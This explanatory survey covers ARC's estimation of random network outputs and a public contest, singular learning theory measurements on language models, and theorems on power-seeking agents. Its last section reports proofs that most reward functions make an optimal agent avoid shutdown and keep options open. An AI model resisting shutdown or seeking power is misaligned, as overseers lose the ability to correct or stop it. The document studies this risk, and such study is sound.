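2. Calculate the cumulants of each weighted sum exactly from the weights.
3. Approximate the cumulants after the ReLU with the first terms of a series, up to a chosen order *K*.
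4. Repeat for every layer and report the means in the last one.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes a deduction–projection estimator, which alternates between an exact step and a simplification that keeps the calculation from growing too large.

The simplification is accurate for wide random networks because their units depend on each other only weakly. In a layer of width *n*, the covariance of two units is typically about 1/√*n*, or 1/16 when *n* is 256. A ReLU reduces this to about a quarter of its value, and the next term in the series changes the result by 2%. But a unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the layer widens. If that variance is 1, the first term gives 0.25 after the ReLU, but the correct value is 0.341.

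In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) found this problem by working out how the error should depend on width. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a fully connected network.) They changed the algorithm to treat such repeated units separately and, for odd *K*, to carry one extra number from the next order. They predicted that as networks got wider, the error would shrink like 1/*n*ᴷ with these changes and stay constant without them. Experiments confirmed both predictions. The basic algorithm was four years old by then, and according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the center's researchers discovered the missing details only because they had started trying to beat sampling.

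### The theorem and its first check

Wu and colleagues' theorem applies to networks with a fixed number of hidden layers as the width *n* grows. The weights are independent random numbers with variance 2/*n*, and each unit applies a polynomial. On average over the weights, the algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order *n*/ε². Sampling takes time of order *n*²/ε², since each of its 1/ε² runs uses all *n*² weights in every layer. The result requires ε² to be of order 1/*n*² or smaller. For less precise estimates, Wu and colleagues prove only that a simpler version of the algorithm matches sampling.

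The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, because a ReLU is not a polynomial, although the group believes it could extend the proof. It also leaves out constant factors, so it would still be true if the advantage began only at a width of a billion.

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks of width 256. They found the true means by running each network on 17 billion random inputs, far more than any method in the comparison could use. With four hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases matched its error with less than 1/100 of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about 1,000-fold. With eight, the fourth-order algorithm was worse than sampling. The comparison counts arithmetic operations, and ARC notes that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the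 code for the hardware.

In another test, closer to the original aim, the group replaced the last ReLU with a rule that outputs 1 if the sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the mean output is the probability of a rare event. The third-order algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, guessing zero is more accurate than sampling when the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's relative error was under 30% for events about 100 times rarer than that threshold. Accuracy on rare events matters more for safety than the general saving in computation, but the event in this test was only a large output from a random network.

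### A contest at greater depth

ARC and AIcrowd then opened the problem to the public as the White-Box Estimation Challenge, with $150,000 in prizes over two phases. Contestants wrote programs that received the weights of random ReLU networks and estimated the mean of every unit in the last layer. The programs could use sampling. Each score was the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the compute budget used, with a minimum value set for that share, and lower scores were better.

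Phase 1 used networks of width 256 with 32 layers, compared with four layers in ARC's test. The contestant hyojun_kwon ran ARC's third-order algorithm at several depths. According to the first version of *A technique census of Phase 1*, the algorithm improved accuracy by a factor of 46 at depth 4 but only 1.3 at depth 32, where it was also unstable. The fourth-order algorithm ran out of memory at depth 32 on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

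Published methods based on sampling did much better, as did cubature, which replaces random inputs with a fixed, evenly spread set. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output, so the input's length can be averaged exactly, leaving only its direction to approximate. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports a score 4.2 times better than the contest's own sampling reference. Several contestants used nearly the same set of 66,048 directions. Team Puffi also entered an improved version of ARC's algorithm with some fitted coefficients (*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*). *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* gives the score of plain covariance propagation.

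| Phase 1 method | Score, in units of 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|
| Covariance propagation | 66 |
| Team Puffi's extension of ARC's algorithm | 16.5 |
| Sampling reference | 6.5 |
| skye_nygaard's cubature | 1.55 |
| Team Puffi's cubature with an analytic correction | 0.91 |
| Leading entry after the final rescore | 0.18 |

*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that two entries were far ahead of the rest, with errors smaller than any published technique could explain, until the organisers' final rescore removed them. Neither entry's method was published, and the new leader's was also unpublished in mid-August.

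One contestant proved that, for an idealised average over very wide networks, no fixed set of up to 66,048 directions with non-negative weights can improve on the standard set by more than about 0.023%. The leading entry's error was about one-fifth of the standard set's, so, as jamesrahenry points out, the entry probably adapts to each network in a way the theorem does not cover.

Several checks in Phase 1 were misleading. Some contestants concluded that third-order corrections made the last step worse, but they had copied a sign error from a standard derivation. That error would change the third-order estimate in the toy model above from 0.802 to 0.846, which is worse than the estimate with no correction. Another contestant replaced one estimated quantity in a tuned algorithm with its true value, and the error grew 8.5 times, because the algorithm's other errors had been cancelling the one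 he removed. The contest's compute meter also had a fault that let some calculations use about twice the computation it recorded. The contestant who found the fault disclosed it and did not submit the affected entry for a prize.

### Depth, width and the square root

Wu and colleagues' theory was weakest on depth. They conjectured from a heuristic analysis that the error is at most a constant times (depth/width)ᴷ, and their experiments up to 12 layers roughly agreed. The contest provided a further test. Under the conjecture, the third-order error can grow about eightfold each time the depth doubles, and hyojun_kwon measured factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8. Team Puffi fitted powers of depth of 2.69 for the third order and 4.13 for the fourth, compared with 3 and 4 in the conjecture. The conjecture therefore describes the general trend, but hyojun_kwon's last factor suggests that the error grows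 faster than it allows in very deep networks.

The ratio of depth to width was 1/64 in ARC's four-layer test and 1/8 in Phase 1. Phase 2 used 16-layer networks of width 1,024, which brings the ratio back to 1/64. The conjecture concerns the algorithm's own error, and sampling changes with width in a different way, so a small ratio does not guarantee that the algorithm beats sampling.

Covariance propagation takes about as much computation as drawing 2*n* samples. Sampling that many times gives an error of 1/(2*n*) at any depth, while covariance propagation's error grows like (depth/*n*)². The two errors are equal when depth² is proportional to *n*, so the greatest depth at which covariance propagation is more accurate than sampling should grow like the square root of the width *n*.

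jamesrahenry measured this crossover depth for a basic analytic method against 2*n* samples. The last two columns below give the predictions of the two rules, each adjusted to agree with the measurement at width 256.

| Width | Measured crossover depth | Fixed ratio of depth to width | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | below 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 128 | 24 | 16 | 23 |
| 256 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 512 | between 32 and 48 | 64 | 45 |
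| 1,024 | 48 or more | 128 | 64 |

The square-root rule fits every row, and the fixed ratio fails at widths 128 and 512. The measurements are coarse. At width 256 and depth 32, for example, the ratio of the two errors was 1.04, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.38. Still, depth²/width seems a better guide than depth/width to how hard a network is for the algorithm. Depth²/width was 1/16 in ARC's test, 4 in Phase 1 and 1/4 in Phase 2, so Phase 2 was harder than ARC's test even though depth/width was the same in both.

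### The second phase

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* explains that variations of sampling had tended to win Phase 1, so the organisers chose wider, shallower networks to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Success in Phase 2 is therefore evidence that ARC understood where its method works, but the earlier failure at depth 32 still stands.

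In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo found that analytic methods beat sampling by about 200 times on the new networks. As written, ARC's third-order algorithm needed 3.7 times the permitted computation, so 504aldo rearranged it to do the same work with less, then added an approximate fourth-order term.

| Phase 2 method | Mean squared error, in units of 10⁻⁸ | Share of budget | Score, in units of 10⁻⁹ |
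|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | | | about 1,200 |
| Covariance propagation | 393 | 2% (scored as 10%) | 393 |
| Third-order algorithm, rearranged | 4.46 | 50% | 22.2 |
| With the fourth-order term | 2.26 | 49% | 11.1 |
| After further savings | 2.13 | 25% | 5.4 |

Part of the last improvement came from a faster way of multiplying matrices, which has nothing to do with understanding networks. Without that method, the score was 7.8, about 150 times better than sampling.

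The fourth-order term depends on a pattern that 504aldo noticed but nobody derived. One part of the fourth cumulant was nearly proportional to the covariance, so a single fitted number per layer could replace a very compute-intensive calculation. Another contestant tested this pattern in a different program and found that it almost vanished in the deeper layers. The two had measured different parts of the fourth cumulant, so the result did not refute the claim, but it led 504aldo to correct a mistake in describing the pattern. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote all of 504aldo's code.

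On 10 September 504aldo was in tenth place. The leading entries had slightly smaller errors and used about 15% of the budget, and 504aldo did not know how they worked. Entries closed on 17 October 2026, and the winners were due on 15 November. The scores above come from the public leaderboard, but the prizes depend on how well each team's chosen entry does on new networks.

### From random networks to trained ones

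All of these tests used random weights and bell-curve inputs. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts training with random weights. The inductive step, which is still missing, would update the estimator after each step of training. Training can make some high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that keeps only the low orders would miss them. ARC hopes to give the estimator "advice" about which high-order cumulants to track.

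In 2025, ARC reported some progress on a simple case, a network with one very wide hidden layer where only the output weights are trained. It said it could write the necessary advice in the space allowed, but was still looking for a fast enough way to use it. Training a network on the estimates has worked only on a very small scale. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, and this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect the estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

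ARC has also published AlgZoo, a collection of small networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters and handles lists of three numbers. They put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters, which handles lists of ten, but did not fully understand it. Language models have billions of parameters, so understanding networks one at a time by hand will not be enough. One of ARC's researchers guesses that estimating the outputs of many AlgZoo networks might not be much harder than for random networks, and that the real difficulty is finding one algorithm that works on any network.

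Real data add another problem because researchers have only examples of text or photographs, with no formula like the one for a bell curve. A language model's accuracy also depends on facts about the world, which nobody can deduce from its weights. ARC would have to separate what the model has learned about the world from how it computes with that knowledge.

This work also does not test anomaly detection, another planned use of mechanistic explanations. An anomaly detector would use an explanation of why a model behaves well on trusted examples, and raise an alarm when the same apparently good behaviour has a different cause. For example, a security camera may show a diamond in its case because the diamond is there or because a thief has put a picture in front of the lens. Estimating an average output well does not show that an algorithm can tell such causes apart.

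### Objections and odds

When ARC announced its target, a reader pointed out that some sampling methods are much better than plain sampling. ARC replied that a mechanistic estimator should be able to beat those too, because they work by exploiting structure in the network and a mechanistic estimator can exploit the same structure. More formally, a sampling method is a program that takes random numbers and returns an estimate, so the matching sampling principle should apply to that program too. This reply depends on the principle being true. In Phase 1, cubature did exploit structure, and no published mechanistic method performed as well.

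A contestant made a related criticism, arguing that failure to predict random networks with little compute at depth 32 counts against the theory as well as the program, because random networks are the ones whose statistics theorists understand best. This objection does not apply to the theorem, which fixes the depth and lets the width grow. It applies more to ARC's wider conjecture. Wu and colleagues believe that someone can find a mechanistic algorithm whose error does not grow with depth, but they leave that to future work.

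Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026 and described the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He also thinks that if the programme is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027.

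## Singular learning theory: from Bayesian theorems to measurements on language models

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the parameters give the same function. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory from about 2001 and proved how such models learn under idealised conditions. Since 2023, researchers at Timaeus and several universities have estimated one of its quantities, the learning coefficient, in real networks, hoping to detect when and where a network acquires new internal structure. The estimates agree well with exact values in one simple family of networks. Nobody has exact values for language models, and most findings there are interpretations that researchers made after seeing the measurements.

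### The free energy formula

In a ReLU network, doubling every weight into a unit and halving every weight out of it leaves the function unchanged. Statisticians call a model singular if it has redundancies like this, or if some small changes to its parameters have no effect to first order. Classical statistics deals with regular models, which have neither property, and measures their complexity by counting their parameters.

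Watanabe studied Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights instead of picking one. After *n* examples, it multiplies each setting's prior probability by exp(−*n* × loss), where the loss is the average of −log *p* over the examples. Rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior distribution. A region of settings can have a high posterior probability because its best setting fits the data very well, or because it contains many settings that fit almost as well.

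The free energy *F* of a region is minus the logarithm of its total before rescaling, so the most probable region has the lowest *F*. (The total has the same form as the partition function of a spin glass, with *n* in place of 1/*T*.) Watanabe's *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) gives the formula for large *n* as

*F* = *nL* + λ log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n* + terms that stay bounded

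Here *L* is the loss at the region's best setting, λ is the learning coefficient and *m* is the multiplicity. Both λ and *m* describe how the volume of good settings shrinks as the standard rises. If *V*(ε) is the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the best, then for small ε

*V*(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(*m* − 1)

A regular model with *d* parameters has λ = *d*/2 and *m* = 1. In a singular model, λ is at most *d*/2 and can be much smaller.

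### Two losses with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights and its loss is *w*₁² + *w*₂². The weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1 and *m* = 1.

Now suppose the loss is *w*₁²*w*₂². It is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross instead of a single point. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the region where the loss is at most ε has area 4√ε × (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The power of ε is 1/2 and the logarithm has power 1, so λ = 1/2 and *m* = 2.

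| Loss | λ | *m* | Area with loss below one-millionth | Complexity terms at *n* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w*₁² + *w*₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.000003 | 13.8 |
| *w*₁²*w*₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 0.032 | 4.3 |

The last column uses log *n* = 13.8 and log log *n* = 2.6, so the entry for the cross is 6.9 − 2.6 = 4.3. If the disc and the cross fit the data equally well, and we ignore the bounded terms, the cross is about e^9.5, or 14,000, times as probable as the disc, even though both models have two weights.

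When the fits differ, the term *nL* grows much faster than λ log *n*. The posterior may therefore concentrate on a region with a low λ and a poor fit when there are few examples, then switch to one with a better fit and a higher λ as *n* increases. This switch is called a Bayesian phase transition.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Mathematicians have calculated λ exactly for only a few kinds of model. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, found a way to estimate it. He proved that if the influence of the data is weakened by a factor of log *n*, the average of *n* × loss over the posterior has the same leading terms as *F*. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted this to the neighbourhood of one trained network. The local learning coefficient is the λ of that neighbourhood, and their estimate of it is

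(*n*/log *n*) × (average loss of sampled networks − loss of the trained network)

They obtain the samples as follows:

1. Start at the trained weights.
2. Take a small downhill step on a random batch of data, add random noise, and pull the weights slightly back towards the start.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. Discard the early steps, during which the loss is still rising, and average the loss over the rest.

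A direction adds 1/2 to the estimate if the loss rises as the square of the distance along it, 1/4 if the loss rises as the fourth power, and nothing if the loss is flat. As long as the directions do not interact, the coefficient is therefore a weighted count of the ways the data constrain the parameters.

Watanabe's theorem assumes exact sampling from a bounded region. Lau and colleagues replaced the boundary with a pull towards the sampler's starting point, and they conjecture that a suitable pull leaves λ unchanged. They also sample using small batches of data, so the sampling is no longer exact. Their estimator is therefore heuristic and needs to be checked.

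### The check against deep linear networks

Deep linear networks leave out the nonlinear function that each unit normally applies, so they only multiply their input by one matrix after another. Many different weight settings still produce the same outputs. The loss *w*₁²*w*₂² is that of the smallest deep linear network, with one input, one hidden unit and one output, when the correct output is always zero. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for λ in deep linear networks of any size.

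Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, found that estimates agreed closely with this formula for random networks of up to 100 million parameters, even when the sampling started from weights found by training. In small ReLU networks, the estimates also matched those of a slower method that uses all the data at every step. This second comparison tests the use of small batches, but not whether either method finds the true λ.

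The sampler needed different settings for each size of network. For the largest, Lau and colleagues used five times as many steps as for the smallest, and made each step 25 times smaller. Steps that are too small make the estimates too low, and steps that are too large can make them too high or cause the calculation to break down.

Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest λ among all the best weight settings, while the sampler starts from only one of them, so the comparison was slightly inexact. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tested five samplers at individual weight settings with a known λ. In small networks, the standard sampler's estimates were accurate at typical settings but consistently too low at the most redundant ones. Two samplers that adapt their step size to each weight gave estimates that were consistently too high at typical settings, but their results were steadier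 and they tolerated a wider range of step sizes. If the step size is too large, the standard sampler can return a plausible but wrong number without warning.

Existing proofs that such samplers converge apply only when the slope of the loss grows slowly enough. Hitchcock and Hoogland proved that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate this condition, so no known theorem explains why the estimates for these networks are as accurate as they are. Accurate estimates for linear networks also don't show that the estimates for language models are right. Furman and Lau wrote that this question could not be answered until mathematicians could derive exact values for deep nonlinear networks.

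### Polygons in a toy model

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues used a shallow nonlinear network for which they could calculate λ. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. Each input it represents has a direction in a plane, and the directions tend to form a regular polygon, such as a hexagon when the network represents all six inputs or a pentagon when it leaves one out.

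The network has 18 parameters. Rotating a hexagon changes nothing, which leaves 17 constrained directions, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. A pentagon also leaves the ignored input's three parameters free within limits, so λ = 14/2 = 7. The hexagon's loss is lower, at 0.048 compared with 0.069. With 100 examples, the hexagon's better fit lowers its free energy by about 2 relative to the pentagon's, but its extra complexity raises it by about 7, so the pentagon should be more probable. With 10,000 examples, the better fit lowers it by about 206 and the complexity raises it by only 14, so the hexagon should be more probable. Chen and colleagues found the predicted transition when they sampled the posterior for different numbers of examples.

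This was an advance prediction, but it was about Bayesian learning. In ordinary training by gradient descent, the loss fell in sudden steps, and the estimated coefficient jumped at each one. Chen and colleagues then proposed that a Bayesian transition underlies every such step. They based this hypothesis on the pattern they had seen, and no theorem implies it. Theorists studying deep linear networks had already described, without using Bayesian ideas, training that moves from simple solutions to complex ones, so the pattern has more than one possible explanation.

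### Stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into five stages by using a fixed numerical rule to find plateaus in the curve, then looked for changes in the model that coincided with these stages.

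In the first stage, the model learned which tokens tend to follow which. In the second, it learned common short sequences. Over the next two stages, it formed an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The circuit consists of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text.

The group expected changes in the coefficient to mark changes in the model. The theory did not predict how many stages there would be or what the model would learn in each, and other researchers had already discovered induction circuits. But the group identified the plateaus from the coefficient alone, and other training runs had similar stages, so the match is some evidence that the coefficient detects real changes.

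The theory fits less well in the stages where the estimated coefficient fell. The two leading terms of the free energy formula cannot explain a move to a region with both lower loss and lower λ, because the posterior would have favoured that region from the start. Hoogland and colleagues note that smaller terms may matter, and present the link to Bayesian learning as an analogy. They also applied the estimator at points in training where the weights were not at a minimum of the loss, although λ is defined only at a minimum.

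The word "transition" has caused some confusion in this work. A commenter on Timaeus's launch announcement asked researchers to say whether they meant an S-shaped loss curve or something more precise.

George Wang and colleagues next estimated the coefficient for one attention head at a time. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) write in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that these estimates distinguish heads with different roles in models whose mechanisms are known. They point out that a change in the coefficient can't by itself show which computation has changed, so researchers have to interpret it with other methods.

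### Susceptibilities and the choice of training data

In 2025 Garrett Baker and colleagues introduced susceptibilities, which measure how strongly a network component responds to a small change in the mix of training data. The name comes from physics, where a magnet's susceptibility is how strongly it responds to a small magnetic field. Researchers estimate a component's susceptibility by sampling around the trained weights, without retraining the network.

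In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used susceptibilities to find 510 interpretable clusters of text patterns in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. Of these clusters, 50.8% match features found by sparse autoencoders, a different tool for interpreting networks. The clusters also stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but the overlap with sparse autoencoders is the more independent evidence. The theory implies that patterns in the data should show up in the susceptibilities, but it did not specify these clusters in advance.

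In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) applied the method in reverse. They used the susceptibilities to calculate which training texts to give more or less weight, then trained a small language model on the altered mix. This made the induction circuit form earlier or later, as intended. In an artificial task about balancing parentheses, they also targeted the local learning coefficients of two algorithms to choose which one a network would learn.

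These experiments are a harder test of the theory than the earlier ones, because Wang and Murfet used it to choose an intervention that might have had no effect. Their reasoning still assumes that gradient descent finds the solutions the Bayesian posterior favours. They also changed the data only once, at the start of training.

### A test in a billion-parameter model

Ji and colleagues at UCLA tested whether the coefficient identifies the components that matter for a task. They studied how Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters, predicts closing brackets. They first identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 components by removing or altering them, without using any geometry. Then, at 154 points in training, they compared each component's geometry with the effect of removing it.

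The standard sampler failed at this scale. It moved each weight by several times the weight's own size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer measured the neighbourhood of the trained network. A pull toward the trained weights strong enough to prevent this made the estimate reflect only the pull, not the data. Ji and colleagues instead sampled only networks whose predictions were nearly the same as the trained network's.

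| Comparison with the effect of removing a component | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Coefficient at the end of training, artificial brackets | 0.64 |
| Coefficient at the end of training, brackets in natural text | 0.16 |
| Changes during training, 118 components outside the circuit | 0.47 |
| Changes during training, 26 components in the circuit | 0.09 |

The last two rows use a count of constrained directions, which is effectively what the coefficient estimate measures within the restricted region. This count hardly followed the circuit's growth. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more influential along directions the data already constrain, so the count does not rise. They had not checked that the same components form the circuit on natural text, so the 0.16 for natural text is less informative than it looks.

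Singular learning theory differs from older methods mainly in how it treats directions in which the loss does not rise quadratically. Within the restricted region, the correction for such effects was only 0.032% of the estimate at one typical setting, and ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of it. Unlike any of the local measurements, the standard sampler's estimates, which reach outside that region, followed the model's growing ability to track the distance to the last open bracket. The standard estimates may therefore be useful for reasons that the local theory does not explain.

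### Gradient descent, simplicity and finite data

The theorems concern Bayesian learning, but developers train networks by gradient descent. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficient's role in determining what a model learns is established only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it extends to gradient descent. They offer some evidence from an image-recognition network trained on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) all led to lower estimated coefficients and higher test accuracy. This fits researchers' existing belief that these settings steer training towards simpler solutions, but it doesn't show that gradient descent samples from anything like a Bayesian posterior.

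Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, questioned what the theory explains about generalisation, or why networks do well on new data. Part of his criticism is that a preference for low λ cannot explain why networks prefer simple functions, because λ measures how easily a particular model represents a function and not how simple the function is. Lau and colleagues agree, and construct an example with one weight *w* between 0 and 1:

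*f* = *w*⁸ × (a simple function) + (1 − *w*⁸) × (a random lookup table)

Near *w* = 0 the model is almost exactly the lookup table, and its error grows only like *w*¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. Near *w* = 1 it is almost exactly the simple function, with λ = 1/2. If the two functions differ by about 1, every *w* below 0.42 matches the lookup table to within a squared error of one-millionth, while only values within about 0.0001 of 1 match the simple function that closely. Bayesian learning would therefore favour the lookup table if both fitted the data equally well. Lau and colleagues reply that the example is contrived, and that weights in real networks act more like the source code of a program than like a dial between two functions. They hope that low λ goes with simplicity in such networks, but nobody has proved it. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, suggested in a comment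 on Skalse's post that much of the dispute came from people wanting more from the theory than it currently covers.

Another objection is that real datasets are finite. Dmitry Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts that the formula is exact in the limit of infinite data, but argues that its errors could be enormous for a large network with a finite dataset. The limit also depends on whether the redundancies are exact. Suppose the loss along one direction is 0.001*w*² + *w*⁴. With fewer than about a million examples, the *w*⁴ term dominates and the direction behaves as if it contributed 1/4. With many more examples, the *w*² term dominates and the contribution is 1/2. The theorem gives 1/2 even when the dataset is small enough that 1/4 is more accurate.

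An estimate made at the scale of the actual dataset can still be informative, but the result depends on that scale. Ji and colleagues found this dependence in Pythia-1B, where the curvatures of the loss ranged continuously from large to tiny. Because there was no gap between constrained and free directions, the number of directions counted as constrained kept rising as they made the measurement more sensitive.

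The dependence on sampler settings is also a practical problem. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists separately tuned sampler settings for its experiments, with 400 to 2,000 steps. Lau and colleagues recommend holding the settings fixed and comparing only relative values when the true λ is unknown. This leaves less freedom to tune, but Hitchcock and Hoogland's results show that a sampler can still be more biased for one network than for another.

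### From geometry to alignment

Timaeus started in October 2023. In its first progress update, it said it was mainly uncertain whether anyone could estimate the theory's quantities at sufficient scale and whether the theory's predictions held for realistic models. By the end of 2024, it considered the scale problem largely solved and said it had verified key predictions. Ji and colleagues' later results with the standard sampler suggest that being able to run the estimator on a large model is not enough.

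The proposed route to alignment is to understand how training data shape the loss, how the loss shapes a network's internal structure, and how that structure determines the network's behaviour in new situations. Researchers could then recognise a dangerous structure as it formed, or choose data that produce a safer one. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares this to the science of steam engines, which helped engineers prevent accidents.

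The *Patterning* experiments support the link from data to structure in small models. The experiment closest to an alignment result is the one that selects between two algorithms that behave alike in training, since a trustworthy system and one that only appears trustworthy might also behave alike in training. But honesty is much harder to define than bracket algorithms or induction circuits. To apply the method to honesty, researchers would need a way to recognise the structure they want, and evidence that the predicted changes still occur in large models trained by reinforcement learning.

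In 2026, leaders of Timaeus and members of UK AISI's alignment team founded a non-profit called Sequent, since renamed Resolution. The founders included AISI's Geoffrey Irving, who had helped propose debate. Resolution aims to develop alignment techniques that give more confidence in the safety of superintelligent systems (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). It has received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving and is recruiting theorists and experimenters.

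## Theorems about ideal agents: power-seeking, shutdown and what training produces

Singular learning theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, and its users hope that gradient descent behaves similarly. Other alignment theorists have proved theorems about ideal agents, which always take the action that best serves their goals. One set of theorems, on power-seeking, implies that for most goals such an agent would avoid shutdown and keep its options open. A second set, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, implies that an agent with ordinary preferences will tend to interfere with its own off switch. Neither set shows what kind of agent training produces. Thornley and colleagues soon trained small agents to test whether they could learn the preferences he proposed as a solution, while the researchers behind the first set mostly extended their proofs. More recently, researchers have begun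 to develop a theory of training.

### Two end states against one

An agent can go left to a single end state, A, or go right and then choose between two others, B and C. It stays in the end state forever, so the optimal choice is the one with the highest reward. If the three rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest, so going right is optimal with probability 2/3.

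Counting gives the same answer without any randomness. Of the six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three states, two give the 10 to A and four give it to B or C. The split is the same for any three different numbers. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) call the full set of rearrangements an orbit. By their definition, "most" reward functions favour going right if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favour it as oppose it.

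Their theorems cover finite Markov decision processes, which have a limited number of states and in which the current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. Suppose that swapping some states turns one set of long-run outcomes into part of a larger set. If the outcomes in these two sets share no states with the remaining outcomes, an agent that maximises its average reward tends to end up in the larger set. The proof extends the counting argument. Whenever a reward function favours the smaller set, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that favours the larger set.

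Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could settle in at least two other states, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, a ghost may be about to kill the player if it goes left, while going right keeps thousands of outcomes possible. Most reward functions over those outcomes favour going right, even though few of these functions resemble the game's real score. Turner and colleagues concluded that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

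Turner and colleagues define power as the average, over many reward functions, of the best long-run reward an agent could get from a state, not counting the reward for already being there. With rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. If the agent can visit the second place only every other step, the power is about 0.58 for a very patient agent. Seeking power isn't always optimal for most reward functions, because a few goals with very high rewards can raise the average. In one environment they describe, it is a detour for most reward functions.

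### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Trained agents are rarely optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition. They considered any procedure that uses a parameter, such as a reward function, to make a decision. The procedure is *n*-retargetable from A to B if each parameter that leads to A has *n* rearrangements that lead to B, and no two of these parameters share any such rearrangement. Every orbit then contains at least *n* times as many parameters that lead to B as to A.

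In the example with three end states, *n* is 2. A procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks A only when the number is 1 has an *n* of 5, although it does not maximise anything. A procedure that always picks A is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli used the example of Montezuma's Revenge, a treasure-hunting video game that is difficult for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. DQN, an algorithm published in 2015, could not train an agent to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could retarget it to the rooms beyond. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, solved the game. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most ways of rewarding the final screen should lead a capable agent to leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that agents will therefore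 seek power once reinforcement learning is good enough. Their analysis of the game was theoretical, and an experimental test would train agents on many rearranged reward functions and count how many left the room.

### The assumption gap

The same theorem can give opposite predictions, depending on what the parameter describes. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first actions and will die unless it climbs down. If the parameter assigns rewards to final screens, most settings favour climbing down, because a living player can reach more screens. If the parameter assigns rewards to first actions, four out of five settings favour another action, and the player dies. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent of the second kind less worrying but less useful. Applying the theorem to a trained network requires knowing which description fits it better.

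Developers also do not choose rewards at random. If they want an agent to stop at step 436 of a million-step task, they can reward it for stopping there, even though most reward functions would favour going on. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that developers try to specify good reward functions, but thought it might be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

Training can change the odds as well. If all three end states have positive rewards, an agent that tries left or right at random and then repeats whatever first earned it a positive reward will go right half the time instead of two-thirds. Algorithms that explore more should come closer to two-thirds, but only an experiment or a theory of the particular algorithm can show how close.

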